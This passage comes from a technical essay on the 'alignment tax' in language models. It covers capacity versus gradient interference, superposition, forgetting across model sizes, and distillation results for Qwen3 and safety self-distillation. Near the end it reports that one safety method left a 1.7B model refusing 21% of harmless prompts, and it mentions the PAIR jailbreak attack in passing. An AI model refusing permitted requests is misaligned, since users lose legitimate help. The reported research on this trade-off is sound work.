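$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

The first term is the extra damage that noise can do through the pattern, and the second is the benefit of learning it. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, learning each new one does more harm than good. This network has enough capacity to represent every pattern exactly, so longer pretraining can make a network more fragile without using up its capacity.

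*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports related evidence, from another method, that longer pretraining can make language models, including OLMo, less stable when researchers perturb them during tuning.

### Room or training method?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) considered limited capacity as an explanation in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. On this account, the better a model fits its pretraining text, the more it must lose to fit anything else. The researchers fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates and compared them at points where they fitted the tuning data equally well. The models tuned at lower rates kept more of their general ability. Limited capacity can't explain that difference, because the models were the same size and had fitted the new data to the same degree.

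Rofin and colleagues trace overtraining to developers lowering the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. Smaller steps let a model settle where its error rises steeply if the weights move, a property called sharpness. In SmolLM3-3B, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant. When the rate fell, both sharpness and forgetting after tuning jumped. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

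The number of pretraining tokens probably matters too. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero for all their small models, and those with longer pretraining were still more fragile. This evidence is not quite conclusive, since a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates. But they also found that sharpness alone underestimated the harm from large weight changes.

A developer can reduce the damage from tuning without adding parameters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes tuning OLMo-1B while mixing in pretraining text, or while switching gradually from the old training objective to the new one. Both methods kept performance on the new task strong and reduced the harm from overtraining. Limited capacity therefore does not explain all of what the 1B model lost under ordinary tuning.

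The best evidence for a real capacity limit is still the 1.3B InstructGPT model, which didn't keep both its old skills and its new truthfulness, as the larger models did. But Ouyang and colleagues gave the pretraining text the same weight at all three sizes, and a different weight might have let the small model keep more of its truthfulness.

### Separating size from tokens per parameter

The capacity argument is defensible only as a claim about how much training has to change a model, rather than how much the model can store. A larger pretrained model can often learn a new behavior through a simpler adjustment, so training is less likely to disturb its old abilities. Small models may also be more fragile because they have had more pretraining per parameter. Both effects can occur in a network with spare capacity, because a change can damage old abilities wherever they share weights with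 new ones.

Telling the two effects apart would take a grid of models that vary in both respects:

| Pretraining text | 20 tokens per parameter | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model | 20 billion tokens | 200 billion | 2 trillion |
| 8B model | 160 billion tokens | 1.6 trillion | 16 trillion |

Every model would need the same mix of text and its own complete learning-rate schedule. The experimenters would then align each model to the same level of safety, using the best learning rate for each, and measure the tax. If size itself protects a model, the 8B model should have the lower tax in every column. If the ratio matters instead, the two models in a column should have similar taxes, and the tax should rise from left to right.

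The nearest existing grid is *EvoLM* (2025), which covers models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters pretrained on 10 to 320 billion tokens. Its 4B model reached only 80 tokens per parameter, far below the level at which OLMo-1B began to decline. After post-training, the 1B and 4B models performed about equally if both had been pretrained on 80 billion tokens, but the 4B model performed better at 160 billion. Too little pretraining can therefore hide the advantage of a larger model, so the left-hand column of the proposed grid might understate the effect of size. The 8B model in the right-hand column would need 64 times the training compute of the 1B model in the same column, but Meta has already trained a model of that size on nearly as much text.

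## Interference between old and new abilities

If alignment training lowers a weight to make refusals more likely, it also changes any arithmetic that depends on that weight. The resulting damage is called interference, and spare capacity doesn't prevent it. Larger models might have less interference if their tasks overlap less or use shared weights in more compatible ways.

### When an update for one task harms another

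Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a task. The gradient $g$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step on task A changes the weights by $-\eta g_A$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on task B changes by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the products. If the sum is positive, the step for A also improves B, which is a small alignment bonus when A is a safety task. If it is negative, the gradients oppose each other and B gets worse.

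Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of its loss is (3, 1) on refusing harmful requests and (−1, 2) on arithmetic. Lowering the second weight improves both tasks, but lowering the first improves refusals and harms arithmetic. The dot product of the two gradients is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient step on the refusal loss lowers that loss by about 0.1 × (3² + 1²) = 1.0 and raises the arithmetic loss by about 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

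The developer can avoid this without adding any weights. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method for the reverse problem, protecting safety while a user trains the model on something else. When two gradients oppose each other, the method removes the opposing part of one:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B$$

In the example, this gives (3, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4). The dot product with the arithmetic gradient is now zero, and the step still lowers the refusal loss by 0.98. If the gradients had pointed in exactly opposite directions, the result would have been the zero vector.

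Sun and colleagues used a similar method in safety training. They computed gradients on small sets of general data, such as reasoning and coding problems, and removed the part of each safety update that lay in the directions those gradients spanned. After instruction tuning followed by DPO, the average gain across their safety and general tests rose from 34% to 43% for a 7B Qwen model and from 20% to 33% for an 8B Llama. The models stayed the same size, so extra capacity can't explain the improvement. Sun and colleagues present interference as one source of the tax among several, including poor data and badly calibrated refusals. Their method also removes shared directions in which a safety update would have helped, so it may give up some of the bonus.

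The formula for $\Delta L_B$ applies only to a small step. Pretraining ends near a point where the pretraining loss is almost flat, so $g_B$ starts close to zero and the formula predicts almost no damage. But as alignment training moves the weights away from that point, $g_B$ grows, and further steps in the same direction do more and more harm. The harm grows fastest where the loss curves steeply, a property called sharpness that Rofin and colleagues linked to overtraining. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports a related pattern in a small image-classification experiment, where the updates that changed the model's outputs most also pointed most strongly in the direction that damaged the old task.

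### Why size might reduce the conflict

Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, called activations, and multiplies them by its weights. For a single example, the gradient for those weights is the product of the activations $a$ and an error signal $\delta$ from the layers above. For one example from each task, the dot product of the gradients in that layer is therefore

$$g_A \cdot g_B = (a_A \cdot a_B)\,(\delta_A \cdot \delta_B)$$

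If the two tasks produce perpendicular activations in a layer, the first factor is zero and their updates to that layer don't conflict. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) demonstrates this by rotating the second task's features to be perpendicular to the first task's. Training on the second task then changed the final layer's weights a great deal, but the predictions on the first task stayed the same.

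Wider layers have more room for directions that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions have an average squared cosine of $1/d$, so doubling the width halves that average. But width grows much more slowly than the parameter count. If depth grows in proportion to width, a model with a thousand times more parameters is only about ten times wider.

A feature is a property of the input, such as the color red, that a network represents as a direction. A small network may have to let its features overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features appeared often, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged like the points of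 a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

The pentagon shows how superposition could cause interference. Each feature's direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. If training raises the response of a later part of the network to one feature by 1 unit, its response to each neighbor rises by 0.31 and its response to each of the other two falls by 0.81. The overlap does little harm when the features rarely occur together, but training on one of them still changes the responses to all five.

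Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, showed that when a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, the squared overlap between features falls roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width. Four families of open language models matched their simple model's predictions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that Liu, Liu and Gore's measurements cover only the final layer, which determines the output token, and don't show what happens in the rest of the network. Elhage and colleagues were also unsure how much of their result carries over to real networks.

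Overlap isn't always harmful. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a series of artificial tasks. Weak features that overlapped heavily with others were the most vulnerable to forgetting, while strong features tended to survive despite the overlap. When fewer features were active at once, they overlapped more but also tended to be stronger, so rare use alone didn't make a feature vulnerable.

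*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) identifies the worst case as a feature that both tasks use in opposite ways. For example, a feature for killing might lead to a refusal when someone asks about murder but to a normal answer when a programmer asks how to kill a process. More width doesn't solve this unless the model also learns to represent the two meanings separately. A large model could therefore have less interference both because it has more dimensions and because it draws finer distinctions.

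### Larger image models forgot less

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) provides the main evidence that larger models retain old abilities better. Bai and colleagues cited this finding as a likely reason RLHF did so little harm to their large models.

Most of the experiments used image classifiers. The researchers pretrained eight models on about 14 million labeled pictures: three vision transformers with 5.7 to 86.7 million parameters, and five ResNets (an older design) with 14 to 62.6 million. They then taught each model to distinguish five kinds of object, including airplanes and cats, and after that five others, including dogs and ships. They tried several learning rates for the second task to make the comparison fair, and recorded accuracy on both tasks throughout.

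The smallest transformer lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task, and the largest lost less than 0.5%. Pretrained ResNets also forgot less as they got larger, but size made no clear difference among ResNets trained from scratch. Pretrained ResNets still forgot less than those trained from scratch when the researchers cut the pretrained models' training on the first task short so that both groups started with the same accuracy.

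Ramasesh and colleagues then measured how much the activations for different classes overlapped, on a scale where values near 0 mean nearly perpendicular. The average overlap between classes from the two tasks was 0.907 in a ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained one of the same size. The overlap fell with size in the pretrained models but showed no clear trend in those trained from scratch, which matches the pattern of forgetting. The researchers called this a partial explanation. Width alone probably can't account for the whole effect, because the largest transformer was only three times as wide as the smallest but forgot at least 13 times less.

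These figures describe what a second task does to a first. The alignment tax is closer to a different measurement in the same study, of how much fine-tuning damaged the original pretraining task:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy before | After training on everyday objects | After training on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, smallest | 5.7M | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Transformer, middle | 19.6M | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
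| Transformer, largest | 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| ResNet, smallest | 14.0M | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| ResNet, largest | 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

The benefit of size is much less reliable here. The largest transformer kept most of its original ability, but every ResNet lost almost all of it after training on the house numbers. The largest ResNet lost more points than the smallest because it started with a higher score, as happened with the InstructGPT models on SQuAD.

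Such a collapse probably doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone. Masip and colleagues distinguish damage to the features from a mismatch between the features and the later computations that use them. If the features are intact, retraining those computations restores the ability. Something similar may happen in language models. Kotha and colleagues, cited by Harmon and colleagues, found that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers it should perform, rather than erasing its abilities.

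### Mixed results in language models

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters. They trained each model on film reviews and then, for longer, on Wikipedia. The best combined accuracy on the two kinds of text rose with model size. But larger models predict both kinds of text better anyway, so accuracy could rise even if they forgot as much as smaller ones.

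Later studies disagree about the effect of size:

| Study | Models | Larger models forgot |
|---|---|---|
| *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* | Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 7B | much less |
| *RL's Razor* | Qwen2.5, 3B to 14B | about as much |
| *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* | a range of sizes | more |

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that when models were trained to translate, forgetting became severe as the amount of training data grew. *RL's Razor* used supervised training to teach models to answer science questions. Larger models started with better general abilities, but lost about as much of them as smaller models did for the same gain on the new task. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) states that its result directly contradicts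 Ramasesh and colleagues, and suggests that model size may help mainly when the new dataset is large.

Training settings may explain some of the disagreement. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that a 14B Qwen2.5 model still forgot catastrophically at high learning rates, but learned the new task with little or no forgetting under better settings. A study that uses one learning rate for every size could therefore exaggerate forgetting in either the small or the large models. Training time matters too. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh et al., 2022) found that wider networks forgot clearly less, but *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes earlier evidence that longer training can eliminate the benefit of scale.

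### Weighing harmlessness against helpfulness

Bai and colleagues ran the closest test of interference within alignment, using preference models rather than assistants. They trained the models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Models trained on only one kind scored far below chance (50%) on the other. Limited capacity can't explain this result, because these models had only one kind of comparison to learn. What they learned about one goal led them to choose the wrong answer for the other.

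In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues trained on both kinds and changed the weight $\lambda$ on harmlessness:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{harmless}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 points in the 13M-parameter model and by 1.5 points in the 52B-parameter model.

The researchers suggested that a preference model may first identify which kind of conversation it is scoring and then apply the matching standard. Larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. The researchers also mixed the alignment data with judgements of summaries, and large models trained on the mixture did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. The loss in performance therefore seems to come from contradictory goals rather than from adding a task.

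This result supports the idea that size reduces conflict, but it doesn't measure the alignment tax. Helpfulness and harmlessness are both goals of alignment, and the models learned them together, so there was no earlier ability to lose. An assistant also has to write text, and could lose abilities that a scoring test would miss. The experiment also doesn't rule out a limit on what the smallest model could compute. If 13 million parameters are too few to recognize which standard applies, the model has to compromise between the two, and the weight determines which one it meets less well.

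### Do truthfulness and reasoning conflict in small models?

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) claims to have found the model size at which the alignment tax becomes a bonus. The study compares 63 models from 16 families on TruthfulQA and on HellaSwag, which Amin treats as a test of reasoning. For each pair of neighboring sizes in a family, Amin divides the change in TruthfulQA score by the change in HellaSwag score. A negative ratio means truthfulness fell as reasoning improved. Amin reports that the ratio turns positive at a critical size, which ranges from 0.12 billion parameters in Meta's OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon. For Pythia, a family of eight research models, the estimate is 3.5 billion. Two families trained on carefully selected data, Phi and Qwen3, showed no trade-off at any size.

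All 63 models are base models, which have had no alignment training, so the study could not measure any loss of ability from it. The study's "tax" is a trade-off between two scores as models grow.

A simpler explanation for the trade-off is that TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and a model that predicts human writing better may repeat more of them. Amin's other results fit this explanation. Reasoning, common sense and general knowledge improved together at nearly every size, and only comparisons involving TruthfulQA showed a trade-off. In 38 of 40 models, Amin also found no attention heads (the parts of a network that pass information between tokens) in which reasoning and truthfulness conflicted. The threshold for counting a conflict was high, but the result offers no support for interference inside the network.

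The evidence for a critical size is also weak. Amin's main correlation of −0.989 is meant to describe models below the threshold of 3.5 billion parameters, but it covers all eight Pythia models, including two larger than that. If truthfulness and reasoning rose together above the threshold, those two models should have weakened the correlation noticeably. The 95% confidence interval for the threshold runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and its upper end exceeds the size of the largest Pythia model. Amin also presents OLMo, another model family, as independent confirmation, but the formula that predicts where the trade-off ends was calibrated on OLMo's scores.

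Amin argues that narrow models cause the trade-off. In the study, dividing both scores by model width changes the correlation in Pythia from −0.989 to +0.963 and makes the correlations in four other families positive too. But dividing two scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation by itself. In an invented example, four models, each twice as wide as the last, have reasoning scores of 30, 40, 50 and 60. Divided by relative width, these scores become 30, 20, 12.5 and 7.5, so they fall as width grows instead of rising.

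| Truthfulness scores (invented) | Correlation with reasoning | After dividing both by width |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 30, 25 | −1.00 | +0.98 |
| 30, 35, 35, 30 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| 30, 35, 40, 45 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The result after the division is almost the same whether the original scores conflict, have no linear relation or rise together. A positive correlation after the division therefore doesn't show that width removes the conflict.

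Amin acknowledges this problem and offers a separate test that involves no division, comparing Pythia-1B's internal states on 16 reasoning prompts with those on 16 prompts about truthfulness. The similarity between the two sets of states fell from 0.725 to 0.639 in the final projection, the step that turns internal states into scores for tokens, and a wider projection raised it to 0.805. But similar internal states don't imply truthful answers. Amin also places the 1B model at the threshold and the 2.8B model above it, although both are smaller than the lower end of the study's own interval.

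### Telling interference from a lack of storage

If old and new abilities merely collide, some setting of the weights can perform both, and better training should find it. If the network is full, no such setting exists. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this by adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions on old text:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

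The old text can come from the model itself, so the method works even when the pretraining data is secret.

In one experiment, 6-million-parameter models were pretrained mostly on English and then trained on Spanish. With the penalty, a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but a model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse in English whenever it improved in Spanish. Storage limits are therefore real, at least for a tiny model trained for an extremely long time.

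Marek and colleagues got a different result with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small assistant that people use. They trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary training lowered its scores on science and general knowledge, but the penalty prevented almost all of that decline, so most of the damage must have been avoidable interference. In a separate experiment on models with equal pretraining loss, larger models forgot less with and without the penalty, but the penalty reduced forgetting far more than size did.

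Looking inside the network could also help separate the two causes. In the simple model studied in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a network that is too narrow leaves some features out, while a wider one can represent every feature with some overlap. If a feature disappears after alignment, the network may have been too narrow to keep it, although Masip and colleagues show that some training methods can also make unused features fade. If the feature is still present but later layers decode it incorrectly, the cause is more likely interference.

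For the alignment tax, the two explanations predict different results in several experiments:

| Change to the experiment | If the model lacks storage | If updates interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize changes to old predictions during alignment | The tax remains, or the model learns less safety | Most of the tax disappears |
| Remove the part of each safety update that harms old tasks | Little improvement | A smaller tax |
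| Replace the alignment data with an equal amount of new information that doesn't conflict with old tasks | A similar tax | A smaller tax |
| Retrain only the final layers on a little old data | Little recovery | Often a large recovery |

A developer could find out which effect changes with scale by running the first experiment on several sizes of one model family, training every model to the same level of safety and trying several penalty strengths for each. If the penalty removes the tax at every size, the small models had enough capacity, and any advantage of the large models under ordinary training came from less interference. If only the small models keep a tax at every penalty strength, they lack capacity. Marek and colleagues' new tasks were Spanish, mathematics and Verilog, none of which required a model to refuse something it could previously do.

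## What distillation does to the tax in small models

Many small assistants are now trained by distillation, in which a small student model learns from the output of a larger teacher. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes eight models from Alibaba. Only the two flagships, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through full post-training. The other six, with 0.6 to 30 billion, learned from larger models. Plotting the tax against size in such a family therefore compares distilled small models with directly trained large ones.

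Distilled students often outscore their own base models, but much of that gain is skill copied from the teacher, which can hide a loss caused by alignment. The best evidence that distillation lowers the tax itself comes from a method that trains the student on text it generates during training.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest method is to imitate the teacher's text. The teacher answers many prompts, and the developer trains the student on those answers, as in instruction tuning. The student minimizes

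$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_T$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer written by the teacher, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. According to the newsletter The Sequence, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to write about 800,000 worked solutions in this way, then trained open Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on them.

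A second method matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that the teacher's relative probabilities for alternative tokens can carry useful information. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. If the teacher writes the first word, imitation raises the student's score for that word and lowers the other two. Matching the teacher's probabilities raises the first, lowers the third and leaves the second unchanged, because the student already gives it 30%. With unlimited teacher text, imitation would average out to the same result, so on teacher-written text matching is mainly a less noisy way to learn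 the same thing. Anthropic's context distillation used matching on fixed text.

Both methods have a weakness when the text comes from the teacher. The student practises continuing the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation has the student write the answer and the teacher score each token:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

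The teacher computes next-token probabilities for the text the student has generated so far, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. Some versions swap the two models in the KL term. Unlike reinforcement learning with one reward per answer, this method corrects the student at every token, but it requires the teacher's probabilities and normally a shared token vocabulary.

Alibaba first trained its six smaller Qwen3 models to imitate text from their teachers, then used on-policy distillation from one of the two flagships. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two steps for later lightweight models that also process images.

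### Which model to compare the student with

Whether a distilled student has paid a tax depends on the comparison. In an invented example, a student learns from an aligned teacher and scores 60 on a test:

| Comparison model | Its score (invented) | Apparent tax on the student | Has anyone published it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own base model | 50 | −10 | Yes, the Qwen3 scores allow it |
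| The same student, aligned directly without a teacher | 48 | −12 | Only for reasoning training |
| The same student, taught by the teacher before its alignment | 63 | 3 | Apparently not |

Measuring the alignment tax in a distilled student requires comparing it with a student distilled from the same teacher before alignment. That comparison seems to be missing. Comparing the student with its own base model attributes everything it learned from the teacher to alignment, while a comparison with a directly aligned student helps a developer choose a method but doesn't measure the tax.

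### Qwen3 against its own base models

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for both base and released models on a few of the same tests. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and MMMLU is MMLU in other languages. The released models can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. The tax, in points, was as follows:

| Model | Distilled? | MMLU-Redux, direct | With reasoning | MMMLU, direct | With reasoning |
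|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | yes | 6.7 | −4.3 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| 1.7B | yes | −2.7 | −12.2 | 15.0 | 4.2 |
| 4B | yes | −4.5 | −10.9 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| 8B | yes | −3.3 | −11.3 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| 14B | yes | −2.1 | −8.7 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| 30B (3B active) | yes | −2.9 | −8.3 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 32B | no | −2.3 | −7.5 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| 235B (22B active) | no | −1.8 | −5.3 | 6.9 | 2.4 |

The smallest model lost 6.7 points in English when answering directly, even though it was distilled, while every larger model gained. In other languages, every model lost points, and the two smallest lost about twice as much as the flagships when answering directly. CapTrack found a similar loss when researchers retrained finished models, and here it appears between a base model and its released version.

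The comparison is rough because the base models saw five worked examples, and Alibaba tested the released models on only a tenth of the MMMLU questions, possibly in a different set of languages. But those differences apply at every size, so they don't easily explain why the small models lost more. The tax also doesn't jump between the distilled 14B model and the directly trained 32B one. Distillation may have made little difference to these losses, or its effect may have cancelled the effect of size.

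Alibaba also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the 8B model. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, which had already imitated teacher text, and used only mathematics and programming problems:

| Test | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
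| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time. According to the report, distillation also raised the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. The gain was one more problem out of 30 in each year's exam, so it is weak evidence that the student model learned to solve new kinds of problem.

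*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a 1.7B model. A variant of on-policy distillation raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 10 to above 41 in 150 updates, while reinforcement learning reached 35 after 240. On a set of logic puzzles, however, a 0.6B student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation improved at first, then collapsed midway through training and only partly recovered.

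These runs compare ways of teaching reasoning, and none of them trained a model to be harmless. The gains are still large enough to hide a small alignment tax.

The teacher may also pass its own alignment tax on to its students. After training the 32B flagship to reason, Alibaba trained it to answer directly, follow instructions and match human preferences. The model's AIME 2024 score fell from 83.8 to 81.4, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 68.4 to 65.7. Alibaba suspected that the broader training had weakened specialized skills, but accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. A student taught by the earlier version might have scored higher on those tests, but Alibaba's report includes no such student.

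### When a strong teacher makes a small student worse

A better teacher model does not always produce a better student. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that small models may learn better from short explanations than from the long solutions of strong reasoners. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Through the Valley* that this finding came from small datasets of about 8,000 examples, and they tested larger ones.

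They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 220,000 mathematics solutions written by R1. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests for some of the models:

| Model | Before training | After 8,000 examples | After more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14% | lower | 11% at 220,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24% | about 6% | 15% at 220,000 |
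| Qwen2.5 1.5B | – | lower | slightly above its starting score at 32,000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50% | 45% | 66% at 32,000 |

All the models got worse at first. The larger ones recovered quickly and then improved a great deal, while the 0.5B and Gemma 1B models never got back to where they started.

Luo and colleagues blame the length of the answers. After 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen answers that included some checking or reconsidering rose from under 5% to about 75%, and such answers were about 2,000 tokens longer in the 1.5B and 3B models. The models had learned to imitate careful reasoning before they could do it. Longer answers have more steps where a mistake can happen, which hurts a weaker model far more. If a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and never corrects itself, it finishes 20 steps without error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 61% of the time. For a model that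 gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the figures are 98% and 90%.

To avoid the difficulties of real mathematics problems, the researchers tested this on random arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations. After 8,000 examples, the 7B Qwen model's accuracy fell by 30% and its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600.

But the batch size also changed with the amount of data. The researchers updated the model after every 8 examples when training on 8,000 examples, and after every 128 when training on 128,000 or more, with the same learning rate. Small batches make noisier updates, which may have caused some of the early damage.

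The tax can also disappear after a later stage of training. Luo and colleagues' 0.5B model fell below its baseline after training on 128,000 solutions, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 13% above that baseline. With only 8,000 solutions, the damage persisted through reinforcement learning.

### Safety training with the model as its own teacher

These experiments concern mathematics. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared three ways of using distillation to make small reasoning models safer, all with prompts from the same collection of harmful and harmless requests:

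- **External teacher:** the model imitates answers written by a 70B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.
- **Own text:** the model imitates answers that it wrote earlier. For harmful requests, an instruction steered it toward refusing, and a filter kept only the safe answers.
- **On-policy:** the model writes new answers during training, and a frozen copy of itself scores every token. The copy sees an extra instruction to refuse harmful requests or help with harmless ones.

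The on-policy method resembles context distillation because the student learns to act as if it had been given the instruction. Fu and colleagues tried 30 candidate instructions and chose the one that most often turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones.

The next table gives the tax averaged over two mathematics tests and one science test, along with the safety score after training. The safety score combines how often a model gives harmful answers with how often it refuses harmless requests, and 100 is perfect.

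| Model | Tax, external teacher | Own text | On-policy | Safety before | External teacher | Own text | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 11.0 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 60 | 71 | 83 | 88 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.2 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 70 | 75 | 90 | 93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 83 | 79 | 96 | 96 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 2.6 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 56 | 68 | 69 | 78 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 67 | 79 | 91 | 93 |

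On-policy training had the lowest tax at every size and the highest or joint-highest safety score. This is good evidence that distillation can lower the tax, because the teacher was no more capable than the student and so had no extra mathematical ability to pass on.

Within Qwen3, the tax also fell as model size increased under all three methods. The smallest model lost the most and still ended less safe than the 8B one, so comparing them at equal safety would probably have widened the gap in tax. The R1-Distill models show no such trend, but DeepSeek built the 1.5B one from Qwen and the 8B one from Llama, so they are a poor test of the effect of size.

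Fu and colleagues also included two programming tests in their average, and with those the on-policy method gave bonuses of 0.6 points at 1.7B and 2.5 at 8B. Alignment probably didn't cause these bonuses, since refusal training is unlikely to teach programming. The 8B model's HumanEval score rose by about 10 points after on-policy training, but it rose about as much after the model imitated the external teacher, and that training made it less safe. A change in how the model formats its answers seems a more plausible explanation, especially since the researchers took only one answer per programming problem.

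The method had some drawbacks that the safety score only partly reflects. The 1.7B Qwen model went from refusing none of one set of harmless prompts to refusing 21%. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting its request, on-policy training protected three of the five models less well than training on their own earlier text.

### Does unfamiliar text explain the loss?

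A common explanation for these losses is that the training text is unlike anything the small model would write. *In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) argues that a large model's reasoning contains tokens to which a small student assigns low probability, and that these tokens hinder the student. Making an improbable token likely requires larger changes to the model, which may disturb more of its other abilities. The mismatch should be worst in the smallest models, whose own writing differs most from the teacher's. It could also help explain the severe tax in Anthropic's small models, which learned from a 52B model's probabilities and from feedback on its conversations.

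Some of Fu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. All three Qwen3 models lost the most when trained on the external teacher's text. The R1-Distill 1.5B model lost less than half as much from that text as the Qwen3 1.7B model did. Both the R1-Distill model and the teacher had learned to reason from R1, so the style of the text was probably familiar to the model.

Who wrote the training text accounts for only a small part of the tax. Averaged over the five models, the tax was 4.9 points with the external teacher's text, 4.4 with the model's own earlier text and 2.1 with on-policy training. Most of the improvement came from switching from the model's own earlier text to on-policy training.

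Fu and colleagues attribute this to which tokens each method changes. On the 0.6B model, they found that the safety instruction changed the teacher's probabilities most in the first 10 tokens of an answer, where a model starts to comply or refuse. Imitation trains equally on every token, while the on-policy method changes little where student and teacher already agree. This explanation is plausible, but their comparison changed two things at once. The on-policy student wrote new text during training, and it learned from full probabilities instead of single tokens. Training a fourth group of models to match the frozen copy's probabilities on their own earlier text would show which change mattered.

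Other results are harder to reconcile with the explanation:

- In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, more of R1's text eventually repaired most of the damage that a little of it had caused. The student may grow used to the style, but then unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine the outcome.
- T5 models as small as 80 million parameters improved after instruction tuning on academic datasets that no T5 model had written.
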